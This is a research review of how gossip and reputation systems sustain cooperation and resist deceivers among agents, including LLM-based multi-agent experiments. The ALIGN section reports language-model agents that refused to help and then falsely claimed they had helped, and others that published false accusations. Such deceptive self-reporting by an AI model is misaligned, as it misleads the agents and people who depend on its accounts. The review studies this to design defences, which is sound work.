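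Agents that learn by trial and error may fail to learn a second-order norm. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learning agent in populations that already followed simple standing or stern judging. With four existing training methods, the agent ended up treating everybody alike. A refusal affects the agent's income only after others have judged the refusal and changed how they treat the agent, and these methods could not trace that effect. Lin and colleagues' own method models the other agents from their public behaviour and uses these models to calculate the indirect effects. With it, the agent earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would bring.

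A group can also avoid the problem of justified refusal by letting agents choose their partners. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) models donors that can help anyone in their group or nobody. Cooperation was almost complete, whereas image scoring with random partners led to cycles of cooperation and defection. Donors that choose their partners can pass over a cheat without having to refuse it. Separating roles also helps. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes a game in which players judge opponents only by how they behaved as defenders, so retaliating as a challenger cannot harm a player's reputation. Clients that choose their advisers and never give advice themselves have both advantages. Justified refusal is mainly a problem in groups whose members both give and receive help.

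### RepuNet: agents that choose their own contacts

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), agents built on language models decide for themselves whom to cut off. The system, RepuNet, prompts each agent to describe the others in words and score them between −1 and 1, rather than updating reputations with a formula. One description reads "James is too self-centered, often prioritizing his interests over the community's needs". Each agent also keeps a record of its own reputation, based on how it thinks others see it.

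After two agents meet, the process runs as follows:

1. Each agent updates its record of the other and of itself.
2. Each decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner. Links run in one direction, so an agent can drop one without the other's consent.
3. An agent that is pleased or displeased with the other may decide to gossip. It picks a listener from its network, taking into account the reputations it has recorded.
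4. The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. It considers the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found hard to believe.
5. The listener updates its record of the absent agent. If it already has a link to that agent, it decides whether to keep it.

A listener cannot form a link with an agent it knows only from gossip, so gossip can lose an agent its existing partners but can't directly bring it new ones. RepuNet's credibility rating also has a weakness, because an agent that behaves well towards its partners becomes more credible as a gossiper even if it slanders others. Buchegger and Le Boudec avoided this by rating an agent's trustworthiness as a reporter separately from its reputation.

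Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. The prompts described half of them as rational and self-interested and the other half as altruistic. The agents faced three scenarios:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.
- **Energy saving:** Residents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that reduces electricity use but causes them some discomfort. They discuss it in pairs and can change their decision every five rounds.
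- **Investment:** A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee can keep its promise or break it.

The experimenters also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
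|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Without reputations or gossip, cooperation collapsed even though half of the agents were instructed to be altruistic. Reputations prevented this almost by themselves, and gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as the margins of error. In a group of 20, agents can soon learn a lot about one another first-hand. Gossip would probably matter more in a larger group, or if a single bad encounter did serious harm.

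Ren and colleagues also mapped the links between agents in individual runs. With RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated. Without it, the network in the investment scenario first formed loose clusters and then fell apart as trustees broke their promises. Results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar with two other models. RepuNet raised cooperation from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

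The agents praised each other more often than they complained. In the energy-saving scenario, an automatic classifier rated about 90 per cent of the gossip as positive, and the most talked-about agents had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. If clients of a deceptive adviser had the same habit, victims might keep quiet while satisfied clients recommended the adviser. But the agents had little to complain about in the energy-saving scenario, where the worst anyone could do was stay out of a voluntary programme.

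### ALIGN: public messages in five tones

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used no altruists and prompted every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In their system, ALIGN, one agent acts, another witnesses the act, and the rest are the audience. The witness publishes a message of up to 150 words in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent can read these messages and consults them, along with its own memories, before acting.

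The main test was a donation game with nine agents, in which a helper gave up 1 point and the recipient gained 5. The recipient was also the witness. Each possible pair met once, for 36 encounters in total, so no agent could return a partner's help directly. The prompts described the game as endless. When they specified a last round instead, most models refused to help even when gossip was available, as game theory predicts.

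Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. They also tried versions in which donors could publish their own account of what they had done, or in which witnesses could send only a 0 or a 1. The table shows how often donors helped:

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip plus donors' own accounts | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
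| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 26% | 47% |

Gossip increased cooperation with every model, but the size of the effect was uncertain and depended on the setup. The standard errors for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were more than 20 percentage points. When the experimenters removed the agents' stored reflections on past rounds, Gemini's cooperation rose from 60 to 98 per cent, while Qwen's and Kimi-K2's fell to zero. In a different game, where five agents met in pairs and both partners chose whether to cooperate, LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17 per cent of the time with gossip, but DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner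 again cooperated every time.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now far behind the best. Zhu and colleagues found that the reasoning models followed their incentives more closely than the chat models, which sometimes helped others even when they gained nothing by it. If newer models continue this trend, gossip should work better on them where a bad reputation would hurt them, but they may also lie more readily when they can gain from it.

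#### A market with reviews

A test with six sellers and six buyers most closely resembles the case of the purchasing programs. Sellers choose between high quality and low quality, which is cheaper to produce. Buyers choose a customised product, a standard one, or nothing. A customised product is worth its higher price only if its quality is high. Buyers then review the seller publicly.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent, and both buyers and sellers earned more. With GPT-4o mini, the share of high-quality goods rose only from 0 to 13 per cent, and total earnings hardly changed. With o4-mini, sellers already offered high quality 82 per cent of the time without reviews. Reviews barely changed this, but they raised the share of customised purchases from 27 to 72 per cent.

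#### Attackers and false reports

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never helped anyone and never published a message. The other agents criticised it and helped it less the more often they met it. Its silence made the test easier. In ALIGN, the recipient reports what the donor did, so when an honest donor refuses to help a known cheat, only the cheat can report it. A cheat that published messages could complain about every justified refusal, and the audience would have to look up the cheat's own record to see that the refusal was justified.

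A second test came closer to this, with two attackers that never helped, praised each other, and published false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones. Two liars are a smaller threat than the coalitions that can defeat other reputation systems, and these two exposed themselves by refusing to help anyone. Attackers that helped most of the time and lied only about selected rivals would be harder to recognise.

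Some regular agents also published false reports without being instructed to. After a donor named Jack had helped, an agent running on Qwen3-235B announced that he had refused, and advised others "to withhold cooperation from Jack". An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for helping when the donor had refused. It is unclear whether these were deliberate lies or mistakes, but either could harm an honest donor like Jack.

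Letting donors publish their own accounts did more damage than these occasional errors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation with most models, but cooperation fell by at least 50 percentage points with Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and LLaMA 4 Maverick. Agents running on these models often refused to help and then claimed that they had helped. Only 15 per cent of LLaMA's accounts were truthful. One Qwen agent reasoned that its recipient would contradict it, but that others might not know whom to believe at such an early stage. The deceptive agents earned less than those that cooperated. A group could discourage such lies by giving an agent's account of its own conduct much less weight than a witness's report.

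#### Do the words matter?

Zhu and colleagues argue that signals of 0 and 1 cannot replace messages in words, because words also convey a judgement. The results support this only in part, and an agreed meaning seems to matter more than the choice between words and numbers. When the signals had no agreed meaning, cooperation fell steeply with most models. One donor running on o4-mini reasoned that a signal nobody knew how to interpret could neither reward nor punish it. Once the prompts defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, four of the eight models cooperated at least as much as they had with words. The other four cooperated 13 to 33 percentage points less, but their results also varied most between runs.

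A witness using words can explain that the refused recipient was a known cheat, while a 0 records justified and unprovoked refusals the same way. This experiment did not test that advantage of words separately.

### Gossip Agents: learning from reputation

Language models already know from their training data what praise and criticism mean. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied agents that start without this knowledge and learn which actions bring the most reward. Each agent watches those near it and holds an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1. When it observes good or bad conduct, it counts this as +1 or −1 and updates its opinion:

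new opinion = *α* × old opinion + (1 − *α*) × observation.

The agent then replaces this opinion with the average of its own and those of all agents within a certain distance. This distance can range from zero, where agents keep their opinions to themselves, to unlimited, where the whole population shares them. The network changes constantly because agents move around or join new groups.

An agent's reputation is the average of all the other agents' opinions of it, smoothed over recent observations. The program adds this number to the agent's reward at every step, so an agent with a bad reputation gets less reward even if no other agent reacts to it.

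Wu and Silva's first test was a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, divided at random into new groups of five in every round. Each agent chose one action towards its whole group. Only observers that had cooperated themselves lowered their opinion of a defector, so agents that defected against each other did not lose reputation. The agents learned to defect when there were no reputations, but cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds when there were, however far opinions spread.

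The added reward can explain most of this result. Defecting earns one point more per round than cooperating. But among cooperators, an agent that always defects ends up with a reputation near −1, while one that always cooperates ends up near 1. This difference is worth two points per round, so cooperating earns more even if the others never isolate a defector. Real deceivers suffer from a bad reputation only if others act on it.

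The second test, a game called Harvest, gave agents a way to punish. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and not at all once an area is empty. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from the game for a while. Wu and Silva set these rules for forming opinions:

- An agent that eats one of the last two apples in view loses reputation, and one that stands next to such an apple and leaves it gains.
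- If an observer sees no apples at all, it thinks worse of every agent in view.
- An agent that fires at another in good standing loses reputation, but firing at one with a bad reputation has no effect on it.

Under the last rule, an agent's reputation stays unchanged after it justifiably punishes another, just as some people left a donor's reputation unchanged after it refused a bad recipient. The rule about empty areas is harsher. An agent that has just arrived gets the same blame as those that ate the apples, so some innocent agents will get a bad reputation.

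Without reputations, the agents collected about 67 apples each at their early peak. They then learned to strip the area bare, and the average fell to about 50. With reputations, the average was above 110. Sharing opinions more widely made the harvest larger and more sustainable, and helped agents aim their beams at those with bad reputations.

Apples were less equally distributed when the whole population shared its opinions than when sharing was local or absent. Wu and Silva suggest that, with population-wide sharing, an agent with a bad reputation was recognised wherever it went. Other agents could remove it from the game repeatedly, which may have prevented it from recovering. Local sharing kept most of the benefits without this inequality. All agents shared their opinions truthfully, and Wu and Silva leave false gossip for future work. A single false accusation would presumably do most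 harm if it reached everyone, since the population would punish an innocent agent as efficiently as a guilty one.

### Open selfishness and hidden deception

In nearly all of these tests, the victim can see at once what the other agent did. In ALIGN, recipients know whether the donor helped, and buyers learn the quality of what they bought from their prompts. In Harvest, the other agents can see who eats the last apple. Such offences are much easier to notice than misleading advice. The agents only had to report a known offender and stop cooperating with it, so the tests leave out the first step of the defence, which is noticing that the advice was bad.

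RepuNet's investment scenario is closer to deception because a trustee can break a promise. But the investor knows what the trustee promised and what it paid, whereas a buyer whose parts fail after two years has no such proof that the adviser knew they were faulty.

Researchers could test this harder case in ALIGN's market by letting buyers learn the quality of goods only several rounds later, or by having good sellers sometimes deliver bad goods by accident, as good plumbers sometimes fail a job in Jurca and Faltings's example.

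## When gossip keeps deceivers out and when it fails

### What selfish agents would do

Zhu and colleagues also worked out when perfectly selfish agents would help one another in ALIGN's donation game. A donor gives up *c* and the recipient gains *b*, the same pair never meets twice, and each agent alternates between the two roles. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Zhu and colleagues require this to hold at every point in the game, which rules out threats that no agent would carry out.

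If everyone knows which round is the last, the only equilibrium is for all donors to refuse to give. A donor in the last round gains nothing from a good reputation, so it refuses. Donors in the round before know that nobody will reward them, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Public reports make no difference, even if they are all true. An adviser that plans to leave the market next month is in a similar position to a donor in the last round.

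In an endless game without reports, the only equilibrium is also for everyone to refuse to help. Only the recipient knows what the donor did, and the two never meet again, so a donor who helps loses *c* and gains nothing.

Reports make cooperation possible in an endless game. Suppose agents help everyone except those reported for refusing. An agent that always helps pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the one after that, and so on. Let the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, express how much a payoff is worth if it comes one round later. The helper's total is then

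−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses gets nothing now and nothing later, so helping is at least as good as refusing if the discount factor γ ≥ *c*/*b*. With ALIGN's cost of 1 and benefit of 5, a payoff in the next round must be worth at least a fifth of the same payoff now. Nowak and Sigmund's condition *q* > *c*/*b* has the same form, with the chance of being known, *q*, in place of the discount factor. In ALIGN's experiments, agents generally helped more often as the discount factor rose, especially those built on reasoning models.

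Under the strategy in the proof, a patient donor would rather help a known cheat than refuse, as under image scoring. This is a flaw, and it arises because every recipient, even a known cheat, truthfully reports refusals, and others then refuse that donor for ever. Agents can easily fix it by ignoring refusals towards anyone who already had a bad reputation, as simple standing does. All messages in ALIGN are public, so everybody knows who had a bad reputation at the time.

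Universal refusal remains an equilibrium in the endless game with gossip. If everyone else refuses regardless of the reports, an agent that helps loses *c*. The same happens if all recipients send false reports, because donors then have no reason to heed them. So the theory shows that gossip can sustain cooperation, but not that a group will come to cooperate.

The proof also shows that recipients have no selfish reason to report honestly. What a recipient earns later depends on its own conduct as a donor and on what others report about it, not on what it reports about others. It neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, so a selfish recipient may either report honestly or lie.

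### When the liars are also cheats

Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, tested whether rumours protect cooperators against cheats that lie. In their simulation, randomly chosen pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each agent's strategy consists of three rules: one for playing the game, one for passing on rumours, and one for starting them. Nakamaru and Kawata considered 39 strategies and sorted them into groups. One group, LIAR, consists of defectors that claim to be cooperative. The table shows how three kinds of cooperator fared against it:

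| Cooperators | How they use rumours | Can liars take over? |
|---|---|---|
| ADVISOR | Start rumours about defectors | Only if true rumours seldom arrive and false ones spread quickly |
| CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR | Typically pass on only rumours from agents that have cooperated with them | No, even under those conditions |
| Cooperators that rely on experience | Judge others by their own past dealings | Yes, under those conditions |

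ADVISOR resisted the liars even when a cooperator rarely met the same liar twice. A victim rarely had the chance to use its experience against that liar, but the rumour it spread protected others. This worked as long as the warnings reached enough agents in time. When false rumours arrived first and true ones rarely followed, the cooperators believed the false ones and helped liars.

CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR removes many lies without requiring agents to check whether each rumour is true. Liars in this simulation always defect, so an agent that has dealt with a liar will no longer pass on that liar's rumours.

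Like EigenTrust, the test assumes that agents that behave well also report honestly. A deceiver that treats its listeners well and slanders only its rivals would pass the test. Nakamaru and Kawata's simulation contained no such agents, because its liars lied only about themselves.

### When lying is a separate habit

In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) dropped this assumption and got a much worse result. They added deliberate lies to a model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak in which gossip had kept reputations consistent despite random errors. Agents play donation games and hold private opinions of one another. Between games, an agent asks a randomly chosen informant about a third agent and adopts the answer as its own opinion.

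An informant follows one of four rules, whatever its conduct as a donor:

- It reports its true opinion.
- It calls everyone good.
- It calls everyone bad.
- It always reports the opposite of its opinion.

Each simulation began with 100 agents, of which 80 or 90 per cent were honest and the same share cooperative. Strategies that earned more then spread. Számadó and colleagues tried 17 values for the benefit of help, from 1 to 5 times its cost, and ran each 100 times. That makes 1,700 runs for each norm and starting point. The table shows in how many of them cooperation stayed above 5 per cent for 10,000 generations:

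| Norm | 80% honest at the start | 90% honest at the start | 80% honest, harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 | Not applicable |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

The best result, 120 runs, is only 7 per cent. The last column applies only to the two norms under which donors gave up some of their own payoff to punish agents with a bad reputation. Larger benefits delayed the collapse under simple standing and shunning, but did little to delay it under image scoring.

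Cooperation collapsed because nothing in the model favours honesty. A report costs the informant nothing and earns it nothing, so the share of liars rises and falls by chance. At the end of the runs, the mix of honest and dishonest informants looked random. Cooperation can survive only while agents can still tell good from bad. If μ is the probability that an agent holds a wrong opinion of another, the condition is

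1 − 2μ > *c*/*b*.

When the receiver of help gains five times what the helper gives up, cooperation fails once 40 per cent of opinions are wrong. When the receiver gains only twice what the helper gives up, the limit is 25 per cent. Chance eventually raises the share of liars enough to push wrong opinions to this limit, and refusers then take over.

Agents that always report the opposite of their opinion also stop the group from settling on one view. Suppose most reports about an adviser are "good". After hearing "good", these agents tell others "bad", and vice versa. Because they hear "good" more often, they mostly spread "bad", so the minority opinion grows whether it is true or false. More gossip then can't bring the group to agreement, although it did when random error was the only problem.

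#### Why the two results differ

Számadó and colleagues attribute Nakamaru and Kawata's more hopeful result to cross-checking. In the older simulation, agents could compare rumours with experience if they had enough encounters, and liars increased when encounters were too few. Agents in the newer model never check the rumours they hear.

I think a more basic difference is that in the older simulation, the same agents lie and cheat. Anything that harms defectors therefore also removes liars, and a liar's claim to be cooperative proves false as soon as another agent deals with the liar. In the newer model, an agent can help everyone and still lie about third parties. Cross-checking would expose such an agent, but that helps only if others then stop believing it or treat it worse.

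According to Számadó and colleagues, reports are honest only if sender and receiver share an interest, lying leaves the sender worse off, or receivers can check what they are told. They argue that standard models of indirect reciprocity exclude all three conditions, because they assume large populations in which two agents meet at most once. If some agents specialised in checking reports, the others would have to believe the checkers' own reports about who had lied, and these could also be lies.

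Systems such as TRAVOS avoid this last problem because each client checks reporters against its own later experience. But this works only if clients hear from the same reporters repeatedly and then deal with the agents those reporters described. That is realistic for five purchasing programs with a few dozen advisers, but much less so for a market of millions of strangers.

Giving reporters a benefit could also change the result. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* describes a model in which gossipers multiply because others cooperate with agents that can spread their reputations. This gives agents a reason to report, but perhaps not to report truthfully, since an agent that spreads false reports can be just as dangerous to offend. However, Számadó and colleagues cite a model by Suzuki and Kimura in which even a small disadvantage to building reputations prevented reputation systems from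 evolving.

The collapse may be less of a danger to software whose honesty does not drift from one generation to the next. Most of ALIGN's agents criticised refusals and praised help even though they gained nothing by it, presumably because of their training. But nothing in the game would correct an owner who made an agent lie by changing its instructions.

### How honest opinions drift apart

Cooperation can fail even if nobody lies. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulates agents that watch one another, sometimes misread what they see, and never compare opinions. It tests the "leading eight" rules, which can sustain cooperation when everybody holds the same opinions.

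A single mistake can spread as follows under stern judging:

1. Anna misreads Ben's help as a refusal and decides that he is bad. Everyone else thinks he is good.
2. Anna refuses to help Ben. She considers this justified, but the others conclude that she has wronged a good agent.
3. Carl therefore refuses to help Anna. The others approve, but Anna, who still thinks she is good, now considers Carl bad.
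4. Dora helps Ben. The others approve again, but Anna thinks worse of Dora for helping a bad agent.

Anna now disagrees with the group about four agents, including herself, after one error. Each of those disagreements can lead to more.

Hilbe and colleagues let observers see 90 per cent of interactions and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. In a population with equal numbers of rule followers, agents that always helped and agents that always refused, followers of stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random, so they considered half of the refusers good. Followers of another rule, called judging, eventually considered everyone bad. Followers of three other rules, including simple standing, considered between 31 and 42 per cent of refusers good, because refusers earned good reputations by refusing to help one another.

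The researchers then let 50 agents imitate whoever earned more, in a setting where help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. They tested each rule separately against agents that always helped and agents that always refused. Consistent standing prevailed 89 per cent of the time, two other rules 30 and 24 per cent, and four others, including simple standing and stern judging, less than 1 per cent. Judging prevailed half of the time, but only because its followers refused everyone and so did no worse than the agents that always refused.

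When two agents with bad reputations meet, consistent standing lets the donor restore its good name by helping, whereas stern judging requires it to refuse. Consistent standing therefore allows agents to return to cooperation after a mistake. But recovery takes time, and new errors occur in the meantime, so cooperation under the best rule rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Wu and Silva cite a more general theoretical result, that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent.

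Some later work changes how agents judge one another instead of adding gossip. Lab Manager describes a "look twice, forgive once" rule, under which an observer considers several of an agent's actions and overlooks some bad ones. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* proposes graded reputations in place of "good" and "bad". Buchegger and Le Boudec's counts are already graded, so one misread action changes a long record only slightly.

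### How much gossip restores agreement

Hilbe and colleagues suggested that their agents might do better if they could talk. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much talk would be enough. In their model, every agent first judges each donor by one action towards a randomly chosen recipient, so two agents may judge the same donor by different actions. In each round of gossip that follows, every agent picks a random peer for each donor and adopts that peer's opinion of the donor.

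If *N* agents gossip for *T* rounds, the share of pairs that disagree about a donor falls to

*e*^(−τ) of its previous value, where τ = *T*/*N*.

A hundred agents that gossip for 100 rounds therefore eliminate about 63 per cent of their disagreements. Under stern judging without gossip, the only stable outcome is for everyone to refuse to help others, however valuable help is. If agents gossip enough, a population whose members help only those they consider good can also be stable.

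Let *R* be the benefit of help divided by its cost, *u* the chance of misjudging an action, and *v* the chance that a donor fails to give help it meant to give. Two conditions must hold. First, *R* must exceed

*R*\* = 1/[(1 − 2*u*)(1 − *v*)],

which is already necessary if everyone has the same opinions. Second, τ must exceed

ln{[2 − *R*/(*R* − 1/(2(1 − *u*)))] × *R*/(*R* − *R*\*)}.

The table gives the results for a group of 100 when both error rates are 2 per cent:

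| Benefit divided by cost | Disagreements that gossip must eliminate | Rounds of gossip needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 6 |
| 5 | 11% | 12 |
| 2 | 29% | 34 |
| 1.2 | 56% | 83 |

These amounts are modest when help is valuable, but the gossip needed grows without limit as the benefit approaches the minimum of about 1.06 times the cost. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same minimum from a more general theory. The figures apply only to keeping refusers from invading a population that already cooperates. If too many refusers are present at the start, they will still take over.

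Agents can also reach agreement by consulting a single source. If each agent consults it with probability *Q* and otherwise keeps its own opinion, a fraction *Q*² of disagreements disappears. When the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up, it is enough for each agent to consult the source a third of the time. This is efficient, but a deceiver acting as the source could choose a third of all opinions in the group.

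Separate gossip groups can agree internally but disagree with one another. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) examines populations divided into equal gossip groups, where the recipient of help gains twice what the helper gives up. It finds that more groups mean lower average reputations, which can destabilise cooperation under stern judging and shunning. Under simple standing, cooperation remained stable with any number of groups. Hilbe and colleagues' poor result for simple standing comes from a harder test, in which cooperation had to recover after refusers took over.

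#### Agreement on a falsehood

Copying a random peer makes opinions more alike but not more accurate. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, gossip leaves the average reputations of constant helpers and constant refusers unchanged. A group can therefore agree on a false accusation as easily as on a true one. Biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

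Agreement among agents can even discourage them from acting on the truth. *Value Homophily Benefits Cooperation but Motivates Employing Incorrect Social Information* (Rauwolf, Mitchell and Bryson, 2015) simulated 100 agents under a norm like stern judging. An observer told every agent its verdict on a donor, but some agents received the opposite verdict by mistake. Cooperation survived more of these errors when agents mostly dealt with others that shared their beliefs.

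The researchers then let agents discover privately that a reputation was wrong. When agents mostly dealt with others that shared their beliefs, those that acted on the truth lost out to those that knowingly acted on the false reputation. Suppose a client's whole group despises an adviser, but the client finds out that the adviser is honest. If the client helps the adviser, the others will think it has helped a bad agent and turn against it. The client does better to keep quiet and go along with the group, so the adviser keeps its bad reputation.

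### When gossip beats experience

Agents may have good reason to prefer gossip to their own observations, even though gossip contains errors and lies. Mitchell and colleagues argue in *On the reliability of unreliable information* that the value of information depends on its relevance as well as its accuracy. Information is relevant if it affects how an agent's decisions turn out. In their spatial model, gossip sustained cooperation even when it was highly uncertain. The relative importance of accuracy and relevance depended on agents' lifespans and the make-up of the population.

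A simple calculation shows why lifespan matters. Suppose half of all advisers cheat every client and the other half never do. A client that relies on experience has to guess at its first meeting with an adviser and knows the truth afterwards. A client that relies on gossip judges every meeting with the same accuracy. The table shows how often each is right:

| Meetings with each adviser | Experience only | Gossip that is right 70% of the time | Gossip that is right 90% of the time |
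|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 70% | 90% |

Poor gossip is better than experience only for clients that never meet the same adviser twice. Good gossip remains better until the fifth meeting. A sensible client would use gossip at first and switch to its own evidence as that accumulates, much as TRAVOS does. If honest advisers sometimes failed, clients would need more meetings before experience became as useful as gossip, because one bad result would no longer prove that an adviser was deceptive.

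Wu and Silva's prisoner's dilemma is an example of the opposite case. The groups changed every round, so agents soon knew much of the population first-hand. This may explain why wider gossip made little difference to cooperation.

### Experiments with people

People rely heavily on gossip even when they have better information. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) tested this with 14 groups of nine students. The students decided whether to give one another money and wrote comments on others' behaviour for later donors to read. The comments carried useful information, as those about generous players were more positive. Donors gave more often after reading positive comments than negative ones.

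But the comments also influenced donors who could see the decisions the comments were based on. These donors learned nothing new about the other player's conduct from the gossip, so a false comment could presumably sway even people who could see the evidence against it.

A follow-up paper, *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008), proposed letting people read several comments about the same person. False gossip should then have little influence as long as it is in the minority. Like waiting for several witnesses, this fails if one liar writes the comments from many accounts.

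In *Gossip and ostracism promote cooperation in groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) studied what happens when people can also exclude those they hear about. Their 216 participants played a game in groups that changed between rounds. Each player could contribute money to a common pool or keep it and still profit from others' contributions. In some versions, participants could send a note about a former group member to that person's next group. In one of those versions, the new group could also vote to exclude someone before playing.

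Participants readily sent such notes, and groups used them to exclude selfish players, which made it safer for the rest to contribute. Excluded players later contributed about as much as the others, so exclusion appears to have reformed them. This is encouraging for groups that let members return, but it may not apply to deceivers that could come back under a new name.

These results may not apply to groups under attack. Számadó and colleagues point out that nobody had a reason to lie in the gossip experiments they reviewed, including both by Sommerfeld and colleagues, who describe their 2008 design as "a benign world without any incentive for gossip authors to cheat". In some other studies, nobody gossiped, and people cooperated merely because they expected that somebody might.

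Peters and Fonseca's trust game is a better test, because investors in half of the groups could gain by misleading rivals. A correction to the paper shows that this competition made exaggeration more harmful. Payoffs were significantly lower after exaggerated messages than after truthful ones only in the groups with competition, where they were no better than after messages that reversed the verdict.

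### Conditions for the defence

| Condition | Evidence | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have no known last round and care enough about later payoffs (γ ≥ *c*/*b*) | Proof by Zhu and colleagues for selfish agents that never meet twice | Everyone refuses to help |
| Agents expect others to act on reports | The same proof, in which universal refusal is also an equilibrium | Gossip changes nothing |
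| True warnings arrive often enough to compete with fast false ones | Simulation of 39 strategies by Nakamaru and Kawata | Lying defectors take over, unless agents pass on only rumours from those that cooperated with them |
| Lying about others has a cost, or receivers can check reports | Simulations by Számadó and colleagues, in which cooperation survived in at most 7% of runs without either | Liars increase by chance until reputations mean little |
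| Receivers have enough direct observations | Mathematical model by Mundinger and Le Boudec | Lies can hold an honest agent's reputation down |
| Agents mostly agree about who is good | Simulations by Hilbe and colleagues and calculations by Kawakatsu and colleagues | Honest agents punish one another over misunderstandings |
| Agents meet too rarely to learn enough from experience | Spatial model by Mitchell and colleagues | Gossip adds little and still brings in errors |
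| Groups can exclude those they are warned about | Experiment with 216 people by Feinberg and colleagues, without attackers | Selfish members keep profiting from the rest |

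## Honest but unreliable agents who get reported

A group that acts only on true warnings can still treat honest agents as deceivers. A client that reports bad advice knows how the advice turned out but usually doesn't know why the adviser gave it, and an honest mistake can do as much damage as a lie.

### One hundred advisers

Suppose a market has 100 advisers:

- 80 are reliable and give bad advice 5 per cent of the time.
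- 15 are honest but unreliable and give bad advice 30 per cent of the time.
- 5 are deceptive and mislead their clients 60 per cent of the time.

Clients consult each adviser ten times, report every bad outcome and never lie. The group blacklists an adviser once it has received a certain number of reports. The table shows how many advisers of each kind it blacklists on average:

| Reports required | Reliable | Honest but unreliable | Deceptive | Deceptive share of the blacklist |
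|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 92% |

If the group blacklists advisers after a single report, it blacklists about 52, and only 5 of them are deceptive. Requiring five reports shortens the list to about 6.4 advisers, of whom 4.2 are deceptive and 2.3 honest. If the group requires seven, hardly any honest advisers are blacklisted, but three of the five deceptive ones also stay off the list.

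More consultations would make it easier to tell deceptive advisers from unreliable ones. If clients consulted each adviser 100 times and the group set the threshold at 45 reports, it would hardly ever confuse the two. By then, though, each deceiver would have misled its clients about 60 times.

A deceiver can also escape by lying less often. Suppose the five deceivers mislead their clients only 30 per cent of the time, so their records match those of the 15 unreliable advisers. However many reports the group requires, only a quarter of those it blacklists from these 20 will be deceivers, as if it had picked names at random. With further consultations, the group could estimate the 30 per cent rate more exactly, but it still couldn't tell whether an adviser's bad advice was deliberate.

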